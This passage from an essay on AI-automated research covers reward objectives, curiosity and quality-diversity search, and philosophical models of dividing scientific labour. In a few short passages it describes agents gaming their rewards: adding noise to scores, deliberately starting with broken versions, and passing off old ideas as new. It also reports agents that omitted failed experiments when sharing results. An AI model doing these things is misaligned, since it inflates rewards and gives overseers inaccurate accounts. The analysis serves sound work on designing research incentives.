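The objective works best when a theory's tools are immature, so that most attempts fail and a few succeed. It can also help a theory that fits the data worse on average, provided some versions of it fit very well. Jiang and colleagues addressed immature tools more directly. A good strategy scores poorly if the program that carries it out is faulty, so they trained a small model only to suggest changes and had a larger, untrained model write the code. On a task of packing irregular shapes, this scored 91.9, compared with 41.6 when the small model had to write the programs itself. Most of the difference came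 from the larger model writing the code, since the score was already 84.9 when an untrained model made the suggestions.

Their training also compares attempts only with others that started from the same earlier solution, as in the original method. Adding the same amount to every score in such a group changes nothing, so once the system has chosen to build on a lagging theory, training does not penalise that theory for its lower scores. The risk is that the system won't choose it. The system of Yuksekgonul and colleagues gives rarely used solutions a bonus but otherwise prefers high scores, and it stores only the best 1,000 solutions besides those it started with. It would therefore discard a theory that scored below a thousand variants of its rival.

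An agent can exploit the entropic objective by making its scores noisier. If a score has normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ, then J equals the average score plus βσ²/2. With β = 10 and σ = 0.2, an idea with a true score of 0.4 gets a J of 0.6 and beats one that reliably scores 0.5. Retesting the winners would reveal that noise had raised their J, but training would already have rewarded it.

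### Rewarding surprise

Training can also reward exploration. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a large β may reduce exploration of directions that score low now but are promising. It adds a second network that predicts how the model's internal state will change with each word or symbol the model writes. The model gets a bonus when the prediction is poor and the model has chosen something other than its most likely next word or symbol.

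The paper tests the bonus on six mathematical problems and a task of removing noise from biological data, using models of three sizes. The bonus improved the average result on five of the mathematical problems and the biological task, and matched the best known result on the sixth. The largest gain was from 0.785 to 0.928, on a problem about Hadamard matrices, which are grids of +1s and −1s. Most of the other gains were much smaller. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the paper does not report how much the runs varied.

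The programs were also more varied with the bonus, but variety was measured by comparing their lengths, line counts and characters, which can all differ between programs that use the same idea. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their network can rate a transition as surprising when it is neither new nor useful. Some results were worse with the largest bonus they tried than with no bonus.

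In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) sorted correct solutions into families, such as different search algorithms or different starting shapes. Under the entropic method, a single family made up 82 to 93% of correct solutions by the end of training. So rewarding the best attempt does not prevent diversity collapse.

The researchers then trained five slightly different versions of the model together and gave a bonus to attempts on which the versions disagreed most. At least three families of approaches survived on every problem, and the best score rose on three of the four. The winning solutions used approaches from families that had died out under the original method. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that keeping neglected approaches can help. But the improvements were small, and they ran each problem only once, so some of the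 gains may be due to luck.

Disagreement between models is a better signal than surprise because of the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for surprise can keep watching a television that shows random static, because it will never learn to predict the static. An AI researcher could likewise keep running experiments whose results are mostly chance. Several well-trained models should agree that static is unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for disagreement would get little reward for watching it.

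Surprise can fail in the opposite way when a theory does badly but predictably. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that revises its guiding principles when results differ from its forecasts. In one run, the system kept designing molecules around large rings despite poor results. It had forecast those results correctly, so it rarely looked for a new principle.

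A curiosity bonus doesn't depend on the score, so it could lead an agent to try a theory that scores lower than its rivals, whatever the reason. But the bonus fades as the theory becomes familiar. It might have rewarded Wegener's first paper on continental drift, but probably not du Toit's patient comparison of rocks a decade later.

### Keeping the best idea of each kind

Novelty search goes further and ignores the score. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it on simulated robots in two mazes. When they selected robots for ending up close to the exit, the robots got stuck in dead ends next to it. On the harder maze, this approach succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting robots for ending up somewhere new succeeded in 39.

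The maze had few places to go, so trying new ones soon led to the exit. The number of possible scientific theories is unlimited, so an agent rewarded for novelty in 1590 could have put Mars at the centre of the planetary system, then Jupiter, then a point halfway between them. When Chen and colleagues required novelty from alignment agents, the resulting method was much safer on one problem and worse on the other.

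Quality-diversity search combines novelty with merit. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, a researcher divides possible solutions into kinds, and the algorithm keeps the best solution of each kind. A new solution replaces an old one only if it belongs to the same kind and scores higher. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) gives the example of programs that find the items two lists have in common. The algorithm stores a program that uses a loop, one that calls itself and one that relies on a ready-made library as separate kinds.

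Having a theory compete only with others of its kind protects it when it is behind for any of the four reasons. It also provides a variety of candidates to fall back on. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) argues for such variety in drug discovery, where a molecule with an excellent computed score may still fail in later tests.

The protection depends on how the researcher defines the kinds. Sorting astronomical theories by which bodies move would have put Copernicus's and Brahe's in separate places. But quality-diversity methods often sort solutions by what they do, and the two theories predicted the same planetary positions. An archive sorted that way would have had one place for both theories and kept Brahe's, which predicted observations of the stars better. Ran and colleagues point out that an archive also protects only the kinds that a search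 has already found.

A theory has to be developed as well as kept in the archive. In the earlier example, approach B needed 200 attempts to catch up with approach A. If the archive divides its attempts equally among the kinds of approach it holds, B catches up after 400 total attempts when there are two kinds, and after 10,000 when there are 50.

Search systems without such an archive tend to abandon ideas that start badly. Ran and colleagues examined 161 runs in which language models designed molecules, chose monitoring points in networks or wrote programs for graphics chips. They found at least some evidence in 78% of the runs that the search had become stuck on a few design principles. At the end of the chip-programming runs, almost all of the ten fastest programs used the same approach, although their code still differed a good deal for three of the four main models.

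The researchers also counted how many programs each new approach received. An approach whose first program beat the current best got dozens more, while one that started behind got only a handful. The approach used by human experts almost always started behind, and only runs that continued with it anyway reached expert speed. These are correlations, and some of the abandoned approaches were no doubt bad, but a right theory could be abandoned in a very similar way.

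Adding variety through more random output, web searches and a second language model did not reliably help, and 74% of 65 molecule runs still showed signs of the problem. Describing a better principle to the model helped in some cases. One model's score rose from 4.00 to 4.70, equal to the best known molecule, while two others gained nothing. On the chip tasks, a description given at the start improved 14 of 46 runs and worsened 21. A model may therefore be unable to develop the right idea even if an archive preserves it.

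Keeping a broad archive of past versions helped in an experiment on AI agents that rewrite their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept every new version that could still edit code. The system was more likely to modify versions with high scores and few descendants, but every version had some chance of being chosen. Over 80 rounds, the share of real programming problems the agents solved rose from 20% to 50%. The system did better than one that always modified its latest version.

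An agent can cheat an archive by presenting an old idea as a new kind, though this can also happen without any intent to cheat. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model decided whether each suggestion was new enough to keep. The archive kept growing throughout the search, but its measured diversity hardly changed after about the first 100 evaluations, because the new entries differed from their nearest neighbours but stayed within much the same range as earlier ones.

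### Paying for improvement

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for getting better at predicting, whatever its current accuracy. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later tried a similar reward on a robot dog, which moved on to harder activities as it mastered easier ones. If e(t) is the error after t rounds of work, the reward for a round is

r(t) = e(t − 1) − e(t).

Rewarding learning progress is close to Laudan's rule of pursuing the theory that is solving problems fastest. It also avoids the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which develops such a reward, explains that an agent makes no learning progress on something it can't learn.

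This reward correctly favours approach B over approach A. A never improves, so it earns nothing. B gains 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, so it earns a reward long before it overtakes A.

The improvement is hard to measure. Suppose the developer compares the first 50 attempts at each approach with the next 50. B's true pass rate rises by 5 points, but the random error in that difference is about 10 points. B would appear to be improving faster than A only about 64% of the time. A less noisy graded score would help. A longer comparison would too, but the developer would have to do more work before knowing whether that work is useful.

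An agent can also earn more of this reward by starting badly on purpose. An agent that reduces a theory's error from 40% to 30% earns 10 points. If it first submits a broken version with an error of 70%, it earns 40 points for the same result. Over a whole project, the rewards add up to the starting error minus the final error, so the agent gains as much by raising the starting error as by lowering the final one. A developer could prevent this by having a separate agent write the starting version and rewarding that agent for making it as accurate as possible. An agent could still earn rewards by learning something easy and useless, such as a long list of random numbers that it memorises a few at a time.

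Progress rewards suit a theory that fits the data worse but is steadily improving, or one whose tools the agent is improving. They don't help a theory that makes no distinctive prediction, because it has no error of its own to reduce. They can harm a theory that conflicts with the data because of a false background assumption. Prout's hypothesis would have lost points between the 1840s and 1860 as chemists measured atomic weights more accurately. The same reward would probably have ended work on the vortex atom by the 1890s, a sensible result, but it would also have ended work on general relativity in 1940.

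A related method judges an idea by what other people or agents later make of it. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* applies this to coding agents that modify themselves, because the agents with the best scores did not always produce the best successors. It rates each agent by the benchmark results of all its descendants. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that borrows this measure and explains that it credits changes that don't raise scores immediately. By this measure, Copernicus's model with circular orbits would have gained credit from Kepler's later model with elliptical ones. But an idea has no descendants to judge until somebody develops it, so the method needs a rule like the one in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which gives even low-scoring agents some chance of further development.

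## Dividing research among many AI agents

A laboratory could also leave each agent's reward unchanged and decide how many agents work on each theory. Each agent would get the best results it could with its own theory, and a less predictive theory would survive because some agents would always be assigned to it. Philosophers have studied this way of dividing work among human scientists, mostly with simple mathematical models.

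### Why a community should split

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) starts with an imaginary day in chemistry. On the morning of 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the numbers. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's that afternoon. Each chemist has acted sensibly, but no one is left working on the phlogiston theory, even though the evidence is almost even.

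Laudan's distinction between accepting and pursuing a theory does not solve this by itself. Kitcher argues that someone who cares only about their own true beliefs should pursue the likelier theory as well as accept it. Working on the less likely theory makes sense for a member of a group.

The argument for splitting depends on diminishing returns. Suppose 100 chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use method A or method B. If n of them use a method, its chance of success is

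p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k sets how quickly extra workers help. Let p be 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, let k be 0.05, and assume that at most one method can work. Everyone agrees that A is better. The first ten chemists on A add 23.6 percentage points to the chance of success, but the last ten of the hundred add only 0.3. On B, those last ten would add 11.8.

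| Chemists on A | Chemists on B | Chance that one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 90 | 10 | 71% |
| 57 | 43 | 83% |
| 0 | 100 | 30% |

Kitcher's formula for the best number of workers on A is (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B)/2k, where N is the total. Here it gives 57. With 14 chemists or fewer, all of them should use A, so a large laboratory has more reason than a small one to keep a weaker approach going. Even if B had only a 2% chance, 16 of the 100 should work on it, though this would raise the chance of success only from 59.6% to 60.2%.

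Choosing between theories is harder to model, because nobody can simply check the answer. Kitcher considers two theories that are nearly equally likely, with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and finds that splitting is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its present problems, u₁ is the value of everyone having worked on the true theory, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the question after a split. If u₁ is 100, u₂ is 70 and p is 0.5, the weaker theory needs a probability of at least 32.5%, so a theory with a 2% chance would not qualify. The threshold is this high partly because the model assigns a large loss to splitting, and protecting a small group would lose much less.

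Kitcher also assumes that nature is "not hostile", so that a theory which overcomes all its anomalies is true. Brahe's system is a counterexample, since it fitted the observations of 1590 and was false. Dividing astronomers among the competing theories would have kept some of them working on Copernicus's, but it would not have settled which theory to believe.

### Prizes for being first

Kitcher then asks how to get people to split between the methods. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 100 use A, each has a 0.6% chance of winning, and a chemist who moved to B would have about 1.5%. Chemists keep moving until nobody gains by it, with 72 on A and 28 on B. The group's chance of success is then 81%, which is close to the best possible and much better than the 60% if everyone used A, the better method.

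The philosopher Michael Strevens applies similar reasoning to the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats the rule as a way of dividing effort among research programmes. The rule works best when a second success adds little for society, as when two groups find the same structure.

Prizes work less well if a method achieves almost nothing until enough people use it. In another of Kitcher's models, returns grow slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. If B levels off at 40 workers, one worker achieves about 0.2% of its potential and 20 workers achieve half. If everyone starts on A, a chemist who switches to B alone reduces their chance of the prize from 0.6% to about 0.06%. If 20 switch together, each has a 0.75% chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can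 move their whole staff at once can help.

A prize also has to come soon enough to motivate someone. Nobody who took up Copernicus's theory in 1543 could have hoped to share the credit for measuring stellar parallax in 1838.

### Agreeing too soon

A community that starts out divided may still abandon the right idea too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates this with stomach ulcers, which bacteria often cause. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, because it used a stain that shows them poorly. For decades afterwards, most researchers studied stomach acid instead. (The medical literature suggests that most had already dropped the bacterial hypothesis before 1954, so the study may deserve less blame than it usually gets.)

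In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 50.1%. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of whichever treatment currently looks better to them, then sees their own results and those of their neighbours. An unused treatment produces no new results, so a run of bad luck can permanently end work on the better one. Groups in which each researcher had only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results.

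Stubbornness also helped. When researchers started with very strong opinions, unlucky results no longer misled everyone at once, and groups that shared everything did best. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

Limiting communication helps only in difficult cases. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the model with other settings. With six researchers, the advantage of limiting communication was about 2 percentage points if the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 53%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, groups that shared everything chose correctly 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for groups in which each researcher had two neighbours. But the groups that shared everything took 20 rounds on average, while the groups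 with limited communication took 1,977.

Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against cutting communication. They recommend collecting more data or having researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse. The benefit of temporary disagreement does hold up across models.

In all these simulations, the better treatment looks worse only through bad luck, so more data of the same kind corrects the mistake. But for Prout's hypothesis, collecting more of the same kind of data made the mistake worse. Keeping researchers divided for longer would have helped only if some of them had made a different kind of measurement.

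### When the workers are copies

Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who can send any scientist to work on anything. A laboratory running AI agents has nearly this power. It can assign 43 agents to method B, and none of them needs a prize or has a career to protect. The essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast calls for agents with stubborn hunches, but an instruction to stay with one theory may have much the same effect. However, Kitcher's monarch can judge every theory's merits without error, which no laboratory can do.

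Copies of one model are likely to divide their work badly if nobody assigns it. They have the same training, so they tend to prefer the same theory. They also tend to try the same things in working on it, so returns diminish sooner. Suppose that every copy after the tenth on a method only repeats earlier attempts. In the chemists' example, 100 copies on A would then have a 24% chance of success instead of 60%. Moving ten of them to B would raise this to 35%, and another 80 could move from A to other methods without lowering it.

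Isolation would also help copies less than it helped Zollman's researchers, who started with different opinions and kept them longer when they communicated less. If ten copies start with the same opinion, separating them preserves only the differences that arise by chance. The laboratory has to create differences by giving the copies different instructions or using different models.

Experiments with groups of language models give some support to these worries. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) measures how much agents must communicate before their wrong lines of search die out. Agents that reasoned more crowded onto the paths that looked most informative, which reduced their variety and the benefit of communicating. More random sampling spread the agents out again. When agents could choose what to share, they often left out failed experiments, which the others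 need to rule out a hypothesis.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, reports that networks of language models, unlike groups of people, tend to converge on the accurate answer because the models already lean towards correct information. This is useful for questions with known answers. For an open scientific question, the same tendency would probably lead the group to the accepted theory, because most of the training text supports it.

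Assigning directions worked well for the nine alignment agents in April 2026, and it also doesn't rely on the agents' own preferences. Wen and colleagues report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. Five quite different methods recovered between 62% and 93% of the performance gap, far more than the researchers' own best attempt. A laboratory that funded only directions its staff believed in would have missed some of these successes.

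Training can also undermine the assignment of agents to different research directions. If a laboratory trains its model on the scores from all directions together, the model learns to avoid the lower-scoring ones, and later copies may put less effort into them even when assigned to them. The laboratory could leave runs in those directions out of training or compare each run only with others in the same direction.

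### Budgets, lotteries and isolated teams

Bowkis and colleagues expect that people overseeing largely automated research will act like a funding body. Reserving part of the budget for weaker theories is the simplest way a funding body can support them. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) see coordination by funders as one of the more promising ways to keep several approaches going.

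A reserved budget can easily be spread too thinly. If a laboratory sets aside 100 of its 1,000 agents, it could put one agent on each of 100 theories or 20 agents on each of five. Assume every theory needs 40 agents to reach its full potential, as method B did in Kitcher's second model. Each lone agent then achieves 0.2% of its theory's potential, and each team of 20 achieves half. In total, the 100 lone agents achieve less than a tenth as much as the five teams, though they cover more theories.

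The laboratory must still choose the five. The philosopher Jamie Shaw objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume people can predict discoveries reasonably well, and proposes that funders allocate money by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants this way since 2013, drawing at random from the proposals that pass a basic check.

For AI research, a lottery has the extra benefit of making laboratories' choices independent. Suppose there are 20 lagging ideas, and each of ten laboratories can work on two. If all ten rank the ideas with the same model, they choose the same two and drop the other 18. If each draws two at random, the chance that all ten miss a particular idea is only about 35%, so on average about 13 of the 20 are studied. However, a purely random lottery ignores any useful information in the model's ranking. Giving the more promising ideas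 more tickets would use some of that information without making every laboratory choose the same ideas.

A laboratory can also keep teams apart so that they don't all adopt the leading approach. This wastes work, because teams repeat one another's mistakes. Studies of people have had mixed results on whether isolation is worth it. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that sparsely connected groups did better on complex problems in simulations but worse in an experiment with real people. In another experiment, groups did better when they communicated occasionally instead of constantly. Teams of agents could follow that pattern by working separately for a week and then sharing all their results, including the failures.

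In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups could perform better when members copied a randomly chosen solution that beat their own than when they always copied the best one. A shared leaderboard encourages agents to copy the best solution. A laboratory could instead show each agent one randomly chosen result that beats its own.

### Grants that tolerate failure

However the research is divided, each team needs enough time before anyone judges its work. The best evidence for this comes from American medical research. In the 1990s, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed scientists for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change projects freely. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had shorter review cycles, funded work described in advance and were hard to renew after a failure.

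*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. Because HHMI had not chosen its scientists at random, the study gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled the HHMI scientists, and measured how each person's output changed after the appointment.

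HHMI funding raised the number of papers scientists published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Changes in their topics also suggest they were exploring new lines of research.

The comparison can't fully separate the effect of patience from HHMI's other advantages, such as money and prestige, or from its skill in picking people who were about to do well. All the scientists were also unusually accomplished, so the same terms might help an average researcher less.

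The result applies only partly to AI agents. A longer term might make a person more willing to take risks by easing the worry of losing their laboratory, but an agent has no such worry. A longer term still stops the funder from cutting off work early, and if the agent is in training, it also lengthens the reward horizon. In the earlier example, approach B needed 200 attempts to catch up with A, so a review after 50 would have ended it whether people or agents were doing the work.

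The study is weaker evidence for obstinacy, because HHMI scientists were free to drop a failing idea and many moved to new topics. Their success supports giving researchers time and freedom, which is different from making them defend one theory for decades.

### When to stop

A protected budget also supports theories that are wrong, and most lagging theories are wrong. The defenders of the vortex atom eventually retired or lost interest, but an agent with orders to keep going will not, so the laboratory needs a stopping rule.

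Under one possible rule, an outside team sets each programme a target for the end of its term. The target should concern the programme's own progress, such as removing a known error, because a target of beating the rival would again favour the theory that currently predicts better. Nobody reviews the programme before the term ends. A programme that meets a target keeps its funding, while one that misses three in a row stops.

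Suppose a laboratory protects 100 programmes, two of which are right. A right programme meets its target 50% of the time, and a wrong one does so 10% of the time.

| Rule | Right programmes kept | Wrong programmes kept | Terms of work paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one miss | 1 | About 10 | 100 |
| Stop after three misses | 1.75 | About 27 | About 269 |

The more patient rule keeps 0.75 more right programmes on average but uses 169 more terms, or about 225 for each additional right programme. It also leaves about 17 more wrong programmes to support afterwards. By the expected-value rule, this is worthwhile only if a right programme is worth more than all that work. The patient rule can also keep a programme going for a long time. With ten-year terms, waiting for three misses would have kept the vortex atom going from 1867 until 1897, about when its last supporters gave up.

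No rule for dividing research guarantees that a right theory is never lost. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, point out that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, even the best strategy sometimes settles on the worse option. A laboratory that never lost a right theory would almost certainly be putting too many resources into wrong ones.

The table also assumes that each term gives a programme a fresh chance. A theory held back by a missing instrument will miss every target for the same reason, so a fourth or fifth term would not help. Storing such a programme makes more sense than continuing to fund it. When human researchers give up on a theory, their skills disappear as they retire, but a laboratory can cheaply keep an agent's model, code and record of failed attempts. It could store them with a note of what would justify starting again, and have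 an agent check once a year whether that has happened.

Setting a condition for reopening a theory works if someone can name the obstacle. In 1590, a Copernican could have written "reopen when instruments can measure an angle a hundred times smaller". Prout's followers could not have made the discovery of isotopes their condition, because they didn't know that atoms of one element could differ in weight.
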